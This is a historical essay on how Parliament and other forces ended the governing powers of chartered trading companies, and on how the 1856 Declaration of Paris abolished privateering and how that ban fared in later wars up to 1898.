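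The British East India Company had about 9,000 Indian soldiers, known as *sepoys*, in 1765 and 100,000 by 1782. The 1782 force was more than three times as large as the one the German states sent to fight for Britain in America. By the 1830s, after further wars against Mysore, the Marathas and Nepal, the company ruled or controlled nearly all of India south and west of the Punjab.

It was unclear whether the company or the government owned conquered territory. In 1761 British forces, largely the government's own, captured Pondichéry, an important French settlement on India's southeast coast. The company's governor at Madras demanded it as company property, but the army and navy officers there refused. The company then threatened to stop supplying the king's troops and the French prisoners, and the government gave in. They agreed that the company would receive any territory government forces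 captured in future, but would repay the cost.

### How Parliament took the company's powers

In 1766 the House of Commons began to investigate the company's position. Its critics argued that British subjects could acquire territory only for the nation. The company replied that it had property rights, and also that it wasn't sovereign, since it held its lands from the Mughal emperor and paid him rent. Parliament left the question open. In 1767 it let the company keep its Indian revenues for two years in return for £400,000 a year, and it later extended the arrangement.

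The company soon could not cover its costs. According to *British India*, a famine killed a sixth of Bengal's population between 1770 and 1772. The company's revenue from its territories fell by £400,000, and its military costs rose by more than £160,000. By 1773 it had to borrow £1.4 million from the government. Parliament attached conditions to the loan, and over the next eighty-five years it removed the company's powers one at a time.

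| Act | What the company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Its free hand in governing Bengal, which also received a new Supreme Court | Its trade monopoly, army and territories |
| 1784 | The final say over civil and military government | Control of its own trade |
| 1813 | Most of its monopoly, and any claim to be sovereign | The monopoly of tea and the China trade, and the administration of India |
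| 1833 | The rest of its monopoly and all of its trade | The administration of India |
| 1858 | Its territories and all its powers of government | Its capital stock and future dividends |

The act of 1784 mattered most for control over war. It placed the company under a Board of Control of six members of the king's Privy Council, whose president was in effect a government minister. The board approved the company's political decisions and could send its own orders to India, though these went out in the company's name. The company still employed a large army, but ministers could now decide what the army did.

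The East India Company stopped trading in 1834 and from then on only governed India for Britain. After the Indian revolt of 1857, an act of 1858 replaced the company's directors with a Secretary of State for India. The company dissolved in 1874.

### How the Dutch and Hudson's Bay companies ended

Dutch critics had less chance of using politics against their company because its directors held so many public offices. A 1622 pamphlet complained that shareholders who appealed to the town magistrates, the admiralties or the States General found the directors sitting there too. The company failed financially instead. Phillips and Sharman write that for most of the eighteenth century it spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade. Thomson also blames corruption among its employees and a decline in its trade between Asian ports. She dates its dissolution to 1796, when the Dutch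 revolutionary government took over its territories and debts. Its charter lapsed on December 31, 1799, according to *The East Indies*.

The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its powers voluntarily. By the middle of the nineteenth century it governed about a twelfth of the earth's land, and the British government feared that the United States would take some of it. In 1869 the company agreed to surrender its territory for £300,000 and one acre in every twenty that the government opened for settlement. It kept its trading posts and the right to do business. Canada took over the territory the next year.

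The company survived as an ordinary firm for another 155 years and became a department store chain. It filed for creditor protection in March 2025 (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Hudson's Bay Company*) and closed its last stores on June 1 (Daily Hive, *End of an era after 355 years*). That December, a judge let it sell its 1670 charter for $18 million to two wealthy families, who planned to donate it to museums and an archive (Global News, 2025).

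### Diplomacy or the cost of empire

Thomson argues that pressure from other states, rather than domestic politics, led governments to stop authorizing private violence. She says diplomacy played the key role in making the English East India Company's sovereignty a problem. The company ruled Bombay under the Crown's authority, Madras by grant from Indian rulers, the Carnatic in southeastern India through rulers it controlled, and Bengal by conquest. Lord Cornwallis complained in 1786 that this complicated system made negotiations with other countries difficult. British diplomats avoided the question of sovereignty in the peace treaties of 1763, 1783 and 1802. Parliament declared the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the company's territories in 1813, and treaties with France and the Netherlands acknowledged British sovereignty in India the next year.

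This explains the declaration of 1813 well, but the company had already lost much of its power by then. Parliament had acted in 1773 because the company was nearly bankrupt, and a government board had supervised its wars since 1784. The three earlier treaties show that Britain could make peace with its rivals without settling who was sovereign in India. The later steps had domestic or Indian causes. British merchants had campaigned against the monopoly for generations, and the revolt of 1857 led to the transfer of 1858.

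Phillips and Sharman, who argue in *Outsourcing Empire* that company-states rather than sovereign states drove European expansion, explain the companies' decline differently. From the mid-eighteenth century, they say, wars between European powers spread to Asia just as the local empires that had sheltered the companies broke down. The companies needed larger armies and had to tax conquered populations to pay for them. They then had the expenses of a government, while their shareholders still expected a profit. Meanwhile, European states were building professional administrations that could rule distant territory directly.

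Their account fits the Dutch bankruptcy and the acts of 1773 and 1784 better than Thomson's. It fits the events of 1833 less well, when Britain ended the company's trade but left it to govern India. If the state could rule India alone, it had no obvious need to keep the company for another twenty-five years. But ministers already controlled policy, so they may have seen little reason to replace an administration that worked.

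The histories of the other companies also only partly support Thomson's argument. In a 1661 treaty with Portugal, the Dutch West India Company gave up its claims to Brazil for eight million guilders. Thomson says this marked the company's end, but Phillips and Sharman note that investors refounded it in 1674 and that it lasted until 1792. Relations with another state helped end the Hudson's Bay Company's rule. In 1866 armed Irish nationalists, the Fenians, gathered on the American side of the border and invaded Canada, and neither the company nor the Canadian province could afford to defend the western territories. But Britain was trying to keep land out of American hands, and the United States was not demanding that Britain answer for the company's violence.

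Later governments do not seem to have rejected company rule in principle. During the late nineteenth-century competition for colonies, Britain, Germany and Portugal chartered new companies to govern parts of Africa, and Germany chartered one for New Guinea. Phillips and Sharman report that some of the charters copied the old ones word for word. The German companies and the British East Africa Company collapsed within a few years, and their governments took over the territories. The British South Africa Company and a Portuguese company in East Africa lasted longer but lost money.

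Phillips and Sharman conclude that company-states had become impractical but not "normatively unthinkable". The revival supports their conclusion, since ministers were still willing to let investors govern an empire if the investors paid for it. Because of the revival, the settlement was incomplete in 1914, when the British South Africa Company still governed Rhodesia.

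## How the 1856 Declaration of Paris abolished privateering

When Britain and France prepared to fight Russia together in early 1854, their navies had opposite rules about neutral trade. British captains went by who owned the goods, so they took enemy cargo off neutral ships and returned neutral cargo found on enemy ships. French captains went by the ship's flag. Since 1778 they had let enemy goods pass on neutral ships, but they confiscated neutral goods on enemy ships. As Piggott (1919) explains in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*, a neutral merchant trading with Russia could not have known which rule applied until one of the two fleets stopped his ship.

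Neutral governments raised the problem before the war began. On January 2, 1854, Sweden and Denmark sent Britain, France and Russia identical notes promising to keep privateers out of their ports and saying they expected security for their ships and cargoes in return. Both countries controlled harbors that an allied fleet in the Baltic might need. The Swedish foreign minister had already warned the British envoy that if Britain went on seizing goods from neutral ships, it would be at war with the United States within six months. Lord Clarendon, the British foreign secretary, answered the notes warmly and did not object to the claim about cargoes.

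The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, avoided an argument about whose law was right by proposing that each country give up, for this war only, any seizures that the other's law forbade. On March 28, 1854, the two governments announced that Britain would not seize enemy goods on neutral ships and France would not seize neutral goods on enemy ships, unless the goods were contraband. Both also said they would issue no letters of marque.

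France gave up little, but Britain suspended a right it had fought wars to keep. *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)* (Yeneroğlu and Budak, 2024) reviews historians' explanations. Piggott, a British lawyer who hated the new policy, blamed liberal ministers who felt guilty about their country's past. Others cite fear of American privateers, the profits of uninterrupted trade, or a memorandum by John Mason, the American minister in Paris. The historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer, who has studied the archives most fully, found that Britain had accepted the neutral rule before Mason presented his memorandum. He gives more weight to the danger that Sweden would lead a third armed neutrality, like the leagues of 1780 and 1800. Clarendon's letters fit this timing. On March 2 he wrote that he wanted to bring British practice on neutral flags closer to what other maritime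 nations wished.

### Russian commissions for American ships

In February 1854 the French government learned that the tsar was seeking American consent to give Russian letters of marque to American citizens. The British and French navies could hope to keep Russia's own fleet in port, but not the ships of American owners, who had the world's second-largest merchant fleet and could have attacked British trade on any ocean.

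The Neutrality Act already prohibited Americans from arming such ships at home. But Mason told the allies that his government could not watch its whole coast and would struggle to enforce the law without the public's help. The juries that acquitted Gideon Henfield and William Walker suggest that he was right. Mason argued that the allies should therefore respect neutral rights, because American merchants who could trade freely would make safe profits and have little reason to risk their ships for Russia.

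Clarendon wanted a firmer guarantee. He told Lord Shaftesbury that he saw no reason to license "robbery by sea, any more than by land". He showed James Buchanan, the American minister in London, a draft treaty under which Britain, France and the United States would punish the captains and crews of privateers as pirates. Buchanan replied that the three countries should instead stop all attacks on private property at sea, which would also end privateering. The British withdrew the draft before the American government formally replied. By then several neutral states were closing their ports to privateers, some after quiet British pressure.

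Piggott found no record of any American who accepted a Russian commission, but British ministers had learned from the scare that an enemy with a weak navy might commission a neutral country's merchant ships as privateers.

The American government meanwhile tried to make the wartime concession permanent. In April 1854 William Marcy, the secretary of state, welcomed the new rule that a neutral flag protects enemy goods and proposed that all the powers adopt it for future wars. The United States then signed treaties to that effect with Russia in 1854, the Two Sicilies in 1855 and Peru in 1856. Other states could join by declaring that they accepted the rules. None of this limited privateering, and the Russian treaty expressly preserved it. Britain persuaded other European governments to stay out, and Prussia told the Americans that it wanted a ban on privateering included.

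In 1855 the Americans offered a new treaty to France alone. Lemnitzer thinks they hoped to divide the allies, because the United States and Britain were by then quarreling over Central America and British attempts to recruit soldiers on American soil. By early 1856 some people in both countries expected war. Britain also risked getting nothing in exchange for neutral rights, which would become general law if the American treaties spread.

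### The negotiations in Paris

The British government now considered a trade. It would accept the neutral rules permanently if the United States accepted a ban on privateering. Lemnitzer (2014), in *‘Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us’*, shows that Britain told France about this idea, and that France turned it into a proposal for a treaty among many states. (Brother Jonathan was a nickname for the United States.)

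Count Alexandre Walewski, by then the French foreign minister, presented the proposal on April 8, 1856, nine days after the peace treaty with Russia. As chair of the peace congress in Paris, he told the delegates that earlier congresses had also produced something of general value. Westphalia had established freedom of conscience, he said, and Vienna had condemned the slave trade and opened rivers to shipping. Clarendon said that Britain would give up its old principles for good, provided that privateering, which he called organized and legal piracy, also ended forever.

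The Russian and Austrian delegates had come to end the Crimean War and had no instructions on maritime law, so they asked their governments for them. Both had permission to agree by April 14, but Count Orlov added that Russia would not commit itself to defend the ban on privateering against states that rejected it. Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and Turkey signed the declaration on April 16, eight days after Walewski first raised the subject.

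The operative part of the treaty, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, is four short rules:

1. "Privateering is, and remains, abolished." The parties promise not to commission private warships.
2. "The neutral flag covers enemy's goods", except contraband. A warship must let a neutral ship keep its cargo even if the cargo belongs to an enemy merchant.
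3. Neutral goods on an enemy ship, again except contraband, are "not liable to capture". A warship may take the ship, but the neutral owner gets the goods back.
4. A blockade binds neutrals only if it is effective, which means that the blockading state keeps enough force there to really prevent access to the coast. A government can't close a port just by announcing that it is closed.

The second and third rules combined the parts of British and French law that were more favorable to neutrals. The table omits contraband and blockaded ports.

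| Ship and cargo | Old British rule | Old French rule | Declaration of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy cargo on a neutral ship | Take the cargo, release the ship | Let both go | Let both go |
| Neutral cargo on an enemy ship | Take the ship, return the cargo | Take both | Take the ship, return the cargo |
| Enemy cargo on an enemy ship | Take both | Take both | Take both |

The last row mattered most to the United States, because after the Declaration navies could still capture enemy merchant ships but privateers could not.

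The delegates drafted the Declaration hastily. They did not define contraband, although two of the four rules depend on it, or say how many ships make a blockade effective. Marcy remarked that hardly anyone had disputed that a blockade must be effective, and that governments quarreled over whether a particular blockade was. He thought the Declaration did nothing to settle that question.

### What Britain gave up and what it gained

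Britain gave up its right to take enemy goods from neutral ships. A country at war with Britain could now keep trading by moving its cargoes to neutral ships, so long as it avoided contraband and its ports stayed open. Many British politicians thought Britain had conceded far too much. When Clarendon presented the treaty to the House of Lords on April 28, Lord Brougham asked whether it was to abolish privateering, and Hansard, the record of debates, records the answer as a simple yes. On May 22 Lord Colchester moved resolutions against the Declaration, according to Hansard's *International Maritime Law*. One critic in the Lords said that Pitt, Grenville and Canning had all called the surrendered right the mainstay of British naval power. Lord Lamington was still urging Britain to withdraw in 1885, according to Hansard.

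In a letter to Queen Victoria that Thomson quotes, Prime Minister Lord Palmerston explained why abolishing privateering would benefit Britain. Britain had the most trade at sea, so it had the most to lose to privateers. It also had the largest navy, which could do anything British privateers might do. A ban would therefore protect British ships while barely reducing Britain's offensive strength. Palmerston recalled that in the last war with France, privateers fitted out in foreign ports had seriously damaged British commerce even while the French navy was confined to its harbors.

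Britain's privateers also had fewer targets than before. The naval historian Paul Kennedy, whom Yeneroğlu and Budak cite, points out that they had once preyed on trade with places such as Ceylon, Mauritius, the Cape and Trinidad. By 1856 all of these belonged to Britain.

Palmerston's argument is convincing about privateering, but it does not cover the right Britain gave up in exchange. The best defense of giving up that right is that Britain kept more than its critics admitted. It could still blockade an enemy's coast and stop neutral ships from going there at all, whoever owned their cargo. And since the Declaration did not define contraband, Britain could write its own list. During the First World War it lengthened the list until, in the words of two later writers, it covered nearly every commodity "except ostrich feathers". No one has shown that the ministers of 1856 planned this, but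 the right they gave up was worth less than Colchester and his allies believed, since a determined British government could recover much of it by calling more goods contraband.

### Why the four rules came as a package

On the day they signed, the delegates also agreed to a separate resolution, proposed by Walewski, that the four rules were indivisible. The signatories, and any state that joined them, would make no future agreement on neutral rights in wartime unless it rested on all four rules.

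Since 1854 the United States had been seeking treaties that protected goods on neutral ships and left privateering alone. The resolution barred governments that had joined the Declaration from signing such treaties. Marcy complained that the powers had tied principles that nearly everyone accepted to one that many would reject. Britain wanted them tied together so that a neutral country would have to give up its privateers to get secure trade.

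At Russia's request the resolution did not cancel earlier agreements. This left Russia's 1854 treaty with the United States in force.

The delegates also undertook to invite every state that had not been at the congress to join the Declaration. Before this, rules of international law usually became general through long practice or dozens of separate treaties, as when Britain negotiated country by country against the slave trade. The seven governments at the congress instead wrote general rules in a single document that other states could join. Lemnitzer's article *‘That Moral League of Nations against the United States’* (2013) calls the Declaration the first multilateral law-making treaty and the start of the method that governments still use to create international law.

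Inviting other states to join had precedents. States had joined Catherine II's rules one after another in 1780, and the American treaties of 1854 to 1856 already let outsiders join by declaration. The 1856 invitations had greater scale and authority because they came from nearly all the great powers at once, including those with the two strongest navies, while the American invitations came from one country that Britain was working against.

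The Declaration was also more limited than its first sentence suggests, because it bound its parties only toward each other and could not abolish privateering for states that stayed out. Clarendon had insisted on this at the congress, saying that governments that refused to join could not claim its benefits. In a war with the United States, Britain would therefore have been free to seize enemy goods on American ships, and probably to commission privateers too, though Piggott found the wording unclear about privateers.

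### Who joined

According to Thomson, forty-two of the forty-six invited states had joined by March 1858. Twenty-two on her list were members of the German Confederation or the Confederation itself, and most of those had no coast. Bavaria, Saxony and the four Saxon duchies had no privateers to give up, but they did have trade to protect. Baden's envoy wrote that inland countries would also benefit, because industry and commerce connected them to the maritime ones.

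The more telling accessions came from seafaring neutrals such as Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. The United States had written to several smaller powers urging them not to sign. Some disliked losing a cheap means of defense, but they had wanted the declaration's second rule since 1780 and gave up privateering to get it.

When Brazil joined the Declaration in March 1858, its foreign minister said that the same principles of justice also called for protecting all harmless private property on merchant ships.

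Four of the invited states had not joined by then:

- Spain and Mexico accepted every rule except the ban on privateering, and did not join fully for another fifty years.
- Uruguay agreed, but its legislature still had to ratify the decision.
- The United States refused unless the powers changed the first rule.

Sources usually put the number of parties in the following decades at fifty-five states. *Paris Declaration, 1856*, a page in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, lists sixty-five. The lists may differ in how they treat the many German and Italian states that soon merged into larger ones.

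### Marcy's counterproposal

Marcy answered for the United States in July 1856, in a note to the French minister in Washington. His government did not object to the last three rules. It would accept the first too if the powers added a sentence that also protected the private property of enemy citizens, except contraband, from capture by navies. This became known as the Marcy amendment, though it revived John Quincy Adams's proposal of 1823.

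Marcy mainly argued that the congress was inconsistent. Armies on land were no longer supposed to plunder civilians. To extend this protection to the sea, the congress should have stopped everyone from capturing merchant ships. Otherwise, he saw no principle that allowed a naval captain to take a merchant's ship but forbade a privateer to do so. Naval crews received prize money too, so the charge that privateers were greedy applied to them as well. A government was also as responsible for its privateers as for its navy if they mistreated neutrals, as privateers were accused of doing.

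He then explained why the ban as it stood would favor the country with the larger navy. He described two countries with equally large merchant fleets, one of which had a much larger navy, obviously meaning Britain and the United States. In a war without privateers, the stronger country would need at most half its navy to contain the other's warships and could use the rest to sweep the other's merchant ships from the ocean. If the weaker country could send out privateers, the stronger one would have to spread its warships around the world to protect its own trade.

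Marcy compared privateers to the volunteers who filled out the small American army in wartime. The United States avoided large permanent forces because it considered them expensive and dangerous to liberty, and it would not abandon that policy just because a congress in Paris had changed the law. Marcy also asked who would decide whether a given ship was a privateer or part of a navy. He expected each government to claim that right for itself, and the strongest naval powers to enforce their own answer.

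Yeneroğlu and Budak trace the American position to half a century of argument in Congress, as well as principle. Farmers in the West and South had opposed paying for a large navy that would mostly serve the merchants of the Northeast. As a result, the American fleet could not face the British one, and politicians counted on the merchant marine to make up the difference.

Marcy was right that the ban favored large navies, as Palmerston had told the queen. Marcy's claim that privateers would restore the balance was weaker. According to figures that Yeneroğlu and Budak collected, about three-fifths of American privateering voyages in the War of 1812 captured nothing. The British took 1,407 American vessels, and their blockade cut American trade to about 11 percent of its 1811 level.

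### Why Britain resisted the amendment

The amendment would have taken away the Royal Navy's power to capture enemy merchant ships on the open sea. Britain had just given up the right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships. If it also had to spare enemy goods on enemy ships, its navy could pressure an enemy's economy only by blockading and by seizing contraband. A continental enemy that Britain could not easily invade would have had much less to fear.

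Yet the proposal was hard to refuse in public. Clarendon had condemned privateering in the name of civilization and humanity, and Marcy was asking Britain to take the same principle further. Merchants in the German port of Bremen campaigned for the amendment and nearly isolated Britain, according to Hattendorf's (2015) review of Lemnitzer's book *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*. Lemnitzer concluded from the archives that Britain would have rejected the amendment anyway, but would have struggled to find a respectable reason.

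George Dallas, the American minister in London, submitted a draft treaty with the amendment in February 1857. Buchanan became president in March, and on April 25 Dallas told Clarendon that he had instructions to suspend the talks. Lemnitzer writes that Buchanan would not consider giving up privateers on any terms until the American fleet was as large as the British. This is a surprising reversal, since Buchanan had told Clarendon in 1854 that protecting private property would make privateering disappear. Either he had changed his mind or he had made the earlier offer expecting Britain to decline it.

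Some British shipowners later came to share Marcy's view. A House of Commons committee on merchant shipping warned in 1860 that a European war would ruin them. Enemy warships could still capture British vessels, while British goods on an American ship would be safe, so traders would hire American ships. The committee had heard that a rumor of war alone had recently led traders to do this. It recommended protecting all private property at sea except contraband. The committee somewhat overstated what the Declaration had changed, because French law had protected enemy goods on neutral ships long before 1856.

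Hansard records that the Commons debated the proposal again in March 1862, on a motion by Thomas Horsfall, a member for Liverpool. Sir George Cornewall Lewis, the war secretary, argued that a promise between two countries to spare each other's merchant ships would be worthless, because war cancels the treaties between the countries fighting it. Other members answered that this could not apply to treaties made for wartime. They were surely right, since otherwise no agreement about the conduct of war could bind the countries at war. Lewis's argument would also have undermined the ban on privateering that his own government had promoted.

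Thomson treats the American position as a real alternative to abolition, since governments could have kept privateers and limited them to attacking state property. She suspects states would have disguised their own cargoes as private. She also writes that twenty other states supported the idea. This seems to be a mistake, because the treaties she cites protected enemy goods on neutral ships but not enemy merchant ships.

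### Whether the treaty was aimed at the United States

Historians used to treat the ban as a formality, because they thought privateering had already died out. The evidence for this view includes the fact that neither Britain nor France had commissioned a privateer since the Napoleonic Wars. Industrial countries could now afford navies in peacetime. Even the United States used no privateers against Mexico in the war that began in 1846. Austria and Prussia gave up almost nothing by renouncing privateering in 1856.

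But Britain gave up a right it had defended for generations to get privateering abolished, and it would have had no reason to do so if everyone had thought privateering was dead. In *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014), Lemnitzer argues that the Declaration was an aggressive British move against privateering because it was the main weapon the United States would have used in a war with Britain. American merchant ships could quickly be converted into privateers, and British trade was spread across the world. On his account, Britain planned to isolate the United States and then make it accept the ban.

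The record of British discussions supports the view that Britain was arranging for the United States to stand alone. In 1854 Clarendon worried that American crews would sail under Russian commissions. In 1856 the cabinet took up the exchange during a war scare with the United States, and ministers discussing the Declaration talked mostly about how the Americans would react. They were almost sure that Washington would refuse at first, but counted on isolation to change its mind. Only one minister warned that they should get American consent before signing. The war secretary wrote that if the Americans held out, they would be "isolated on a point in which the whole civilized world" opposed them. Thomson also quotes this letter and reaches the same conclusion.

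But overall she reads the Declaration as a bargain among states of very unequal power, in which the weaker ones got something real. She doubts that the powerful simply imposed their interests, and she could not tell why Walewski made his proposal. Lemnitzer's finding that Britain had told France about its idea largely explains this, though France also had its own reasons. Drouyn de Lhuys had said in 1854 that privateering should be abolished, but that other parts of maritime law should improve at the same time.

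The evidence favors Lemnitzer on why Britain wanted the treaty and why it acted in 1856, but Thomson's bargain better explains why so many other states joined. Denmark and Sweden had no interest in disarming the United States, and they would hardly have given up privateers without the treaty's protection for their trade. The older view explains why most signatories thought they were giving up little. It does not explain the positions of Britain and the United States, which had the two largest merchant fleets and took the question most seriously.

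This account holds even if American privateers would have done little harm. Their record in the War of 1812 was mixed, and navies were switching to steam, which would have made a converted merchant ship easier to catch. But most merchant ships still used sails, so a fast raider would have found plenty of slow targets. British ministers could not be sure how such a war would go, and Palmerston's memories of French privateers gave him reason to worry.

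The plan to force American consent failed. According to Lemnitzer's (2014) chapter *‘That Moral League of Nations Against the United States’*, the Marcy amendment remained official American policy until the Hague conference of 1907. The United States never joined the Declaration, so it kept the legal right to commission the privateers that Britain had most wanted to ban.

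## Whether the ban on privateering held, 1856 to 1914

Neither side in the American Civil War, the first major war after the Declaration of Paris, had joined the declaration, as Lemnitzer points out in *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War* (2014). The United States had refused, and the Confederacy, the Southern states that seceded in 1860 and 1861, had not existed in 1856. On April 17, 1861, days after the war began, the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, invited shipowners to apply for letters of marque. He had almost no navy. The Union had only forty-two warships in commission and needed them to blockade the Southern ports, so every ship it sent after a privateer would leave one fewer for the blockade.

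Davis was using privateers the way the United States had always said a weak naval power should. The Union was now in Britain's old position, with the larger navy and a merchant fleet to protect. President Abraham Lincoln responded by proclaiming a blockade and announcing that his government would punish Confederate privateers as pirates.

### Seward's offer to join the Declaration

On April 24, within a week of Davis's announcement, Lincoln's secretary of state, William Seward, told American ministers in eight European countries to offer to join the Declaration. They were to ask again for the Marcy amendment, a condition the United States had insisted on for more than sixty years, but could accept the four rules without it.

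Seward regarded the Southerners as American citizens in revolt, so he held that a treaty signed by the United States would be "obligatory equally upon disloyal as upon loyal citizens". If the European governments accepted this, Confederate commissions would be invalid, and European navies might have to treat the crews as pirates. Treating them as pirates would still require a generous reading of the Declaration, which abolished privateering but specified no punishment for it.

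Britain had made this argument much harder to accept by declaring its neutrality on May 13, which recognized the Confederacy as a belligerent, though not as an independent country. A belligerent that had not joined the Declaration of Paris could still commission privateers. The British foreign secretary, Lord Russell, was willing to sign a treaty with the United States, but in August he added a written statement that the treaty would have no "bearing, direct or indirect, on the internal differences" there.

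France insisted on the same statement. William Dayton, the American minister in Paris, reported his talk with the French foreign minister, Édouard Thouvenel, in the dispatch *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward*. Thouvenel said that without the statement, the treaty might oblige France and Britain to hunt down Southern privateers as pirates. Both governments would rather lose the American signature than be drawn into the war. Dayton replied that the statement would release them from a duty they admitted was in the treaty. Seward rejected the statement in September, and the talks ended.

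Historians have disagreed about what each side wanted. E. D. Adams, in *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, a chapter of his history of Britain and the Civil War, compares three earlier accounts:

- Henry Adams, whose father was the American minister in London, accused Russell of deceit. He thought Britain wanted to be free to seize enemy goods on neutral ships again after the war.
- Frederic Bancroft, Seward's biographer, thought Seward had set a trap to make Europe act against Southern privateers.
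- Charles Francis Adams Jr., Henry's brother, decided in 1912 that Seward wanted a pretext for a foreign war that might reunite the country.

The dates count against the last theory, since Seward made the offer before he knew that Britain would recognize the Confederacy as a belligerent. He also made it to nearly every important maritime government in Europe, and he is unlikely to have wanted war with all of them. Henry Adams's theory also looks weak, because British records show Russell trying to include privateering in his own proposals until Thouvenel objected. Bancroft's explanation fits the evidence best. In July, when the European position was clear, Seward still urged Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, to conclude the treaty first and settle its effect on the South afterwards.

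Britain and France meanwhile approached the Confederates, through their consuls, about the rules that protected neutral trade. In July Davis and his cabinet agreed to the two points on neutral ships and cargoes, and to take responsibility for their privateers' misconduct, according to Emerging Civil War's *Blockade, Privateering, and the 1856 Declaration of Paris* (2022). They would not give up privateering. Russell had already told Lyons that Britain would make any government that issued letters of marque pay for wrongful losses to British subjects. He thought this would achieve part of the Declaration's purpose "without the adoption of any new principle". He was probably right about neutral trade, but the rule did not protect Northern shipowners.

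### The piracy trials

The Union could still carry out its threat in its own courts. The privateer *Savannah* left Charleston on June 2, 1861, and captured a merchant brig the next day. It then chased another ship, which turned out to be the warship USS *Perry*, and surrendered after a short fight. In October, thirteen of its men, including the captain, went on trial for piracy in New York and faced the death penalty.

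The Confederate privateers' defense was that they held a commission. As with the Barbary corsairs, the question was whether the government that issued it had the right to do so. The Union said the Confederate government had no legal existence. But the Union was also blockading the Southern coast, and a blockade is an act of war that neutrals respect only because there are two belligerents.

The Confederate government selected Union prisoners of war, made their names public and threatened to execute one for each privateer hanged. The New York jury could not agree on a verdict. That same month, a Philadelphia jury convicted William Smith, a member of the crew that the privateer *Jefferson Davis* had put aboard a captured schooner. The Union never hanged him. It dropped the prosecutions, treated the crews as prisoners of war and later exchanged them.

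The threat of retaliation probably mattered more than the law. Whatever Lincoln's reasons, his government conceded in practice that Confederate privateers were not pirates.

### How closed ports ended the business

On June 1, 1861, Britain prohibited the warships and privateers of both sides in the American Civil War from bringing prizes into any port in the United Kingdom or its colonies. Nine days later, France issued a milder rule that let captors bring prizes in but not sell them. Other maritime states issued their own declarations. Bernard, in *A Historical Account of the Neutrality of Great Britain* (1870), explains that these restrictions were voluntary, since international law let a neutral admit prizes, admit them without allowing sales, or keep them out, as long as it treated both sides alike.

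The British rule formally treated both sides alike, but in practice it favored the Union, whose captors could use their own ports, while Confederate captors had to get past the blockade to reach theirs. Confederate agents in London protested without success. Seward was angry that Britain had recognized the South as a belligerent, but he told Lyons that the order would probably be "a death-blow to Southern privateering".

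The Confederate privateer *Jefferson Davis* slipped out of Charleston on June 28, 1861, stayed at sea for almost two months and took nine prizes, more than most American privateers took in earlier wars.

| What happened to the prize | Number |
|---|---|
| Reached a Southern port for a court hearing | 2 |
| Released to carry prisoners away | 3 |
| Burned at sea | 1 |
| Recaptured by the Union navy | 1 |
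| Driven ashore and destroyed | 1 |
| Retaken by the captured ship's cook, who killed three of the captors and sailed her to New York | 1 |

Only the two prizes that reached a court could earn the owners any money. The *Jefferson Davis* ran aground in August while trying to enter St. Augustine, Florida, and her owners lost the ship.

Some Confederate privateers near Cape Hatteras, in North Carolina, did well without neutral ports because they could dash out at passing ships and return to sheltered water close by. The Union ended this by capturing the forts there in August. After the first year, Bernard found few or no Confederate privateers.

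Wagner credits the Declaration with keeping Confederate privateers out of European waters, but it contributed only indirectly. Sweden and Denmark had already promised in 1854, before the Declaration, to close their ports to privateers. The Declaration left neutral governments with little to lose by doing so. A country that expected to use privateers in its next war had a reason to keep foreign ports open to prizes, but by 1861 nearly every European maritime power had given up privateers.

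### Naval raiders and the Union's unused law

The most successful Confederate raiders, including the *Alabama*, the *Florida* and the *Shenandoah*, were not privateers, although Northerners often called them that. The Confederate government owned them, and its naval officers commanded them. The *Alabama* left Liverpool apparently unarmed in July 1862, took on guns in the Azores and captured about sixty-five merchant vessels.

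Britain's ban on bringing prizes into its ports applied to these raiders too, so their captains burned most of the ships they captured. The crews received wages and a vague promise that the government would pay them for the destroyed ships after the war. A privateer's shareholders needed income from prizes, but a navy could operate without it. Closing the ports therefore stopped people from raiding for profit without stopping a government from destroying enemy trade.

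In January 1862 Britain also limited visits by the warships and privateers of both sides. They normally had to leave within twenty-four hours, and could take only enough coal to reach their nearest home port or a closer destination. They could not take on coal again at any British port for three months without special permission.

A private shipyard had built the raider *Alabama*, but the United States held the British government responsible for letting her leave and claimed compensation. Britain paid after an arbitration in 1872. Because the shipbuilders did not pay, the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American naval think tank, cites the case as a warning that taxpayers may have to pay for private adventures.

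The Union considered using privateers itself. In March 1863 Congress authorized Lincoln to issue letters of marque for the next three years. The Confederacy had hardly any merchant ships to capture, so Union privateers would mostly have chased blockade runners, many of them British. Stopping the wrong British ship could have started a war that both Britain and the Union had been trying to avoid. Seward valued the law partly as a threat to Britain, where shipyards were building more vessels for the Confederacy. Lincoln issued no commissions under it.

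### Chile in 1865 and Prussia in 1870

In the war of 1865 to 1866 between Spain and Chile, only Chile had joined the Declaration. Thomson writes that Chile was still free to commission privateers, because Spain had kept the right to do so and the ban applied only between parties. Chile had good reason to use them, since it had a small navy and a long coast. But the legal right was of little help, because Chile lacked suitable ships and needed to find them abroad, and Spain was fighting far from home and had little trade in the Pacific. In January 1866 American officials seized the steamer *Meteor* in New York on suspicion that she would fight for Chile.

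The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was a better test, since both countries had joined the Declaration. Prussia had a much weaker navy than France, and in July its king invited German shipowners to provide vessels for a "volunteer navy". The owners would find the crews, but the officers and men would enter naval service for the war and follow naval discipline. The government promised rewards for destroying French warships.

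France saw Prussia's plan for a volunteer naval force as privateering under another name and asked Britain whether it violated the Declaration. The Law Officers of the Crown, the British government's legal advisers, answered that there were "substantial differences". Prussia would control the volunteers as it controlled its navy, and the volunteers were meant to attack warships rather than merchant ships.

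France had reason to object, because private people would have owned the ships, hired the men and collected a reward for success. The Law Officers would have had to agree with France if they had defined a privateer by ownership or by the hope of gain, but they looked mainly at who would command. Their opinion had no practical effect, because Prussia never formed the force, but it showed how a government could use private ships without openly breaking the ban.

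### The war of 1898

Neither Spain nor the United States was bound by the ban when they went to war in April 1898. On April 25, the day Congress declared war, *The New York Times* ran the front-page headline "Spain to Use Privateers", but neither country commissioned any.

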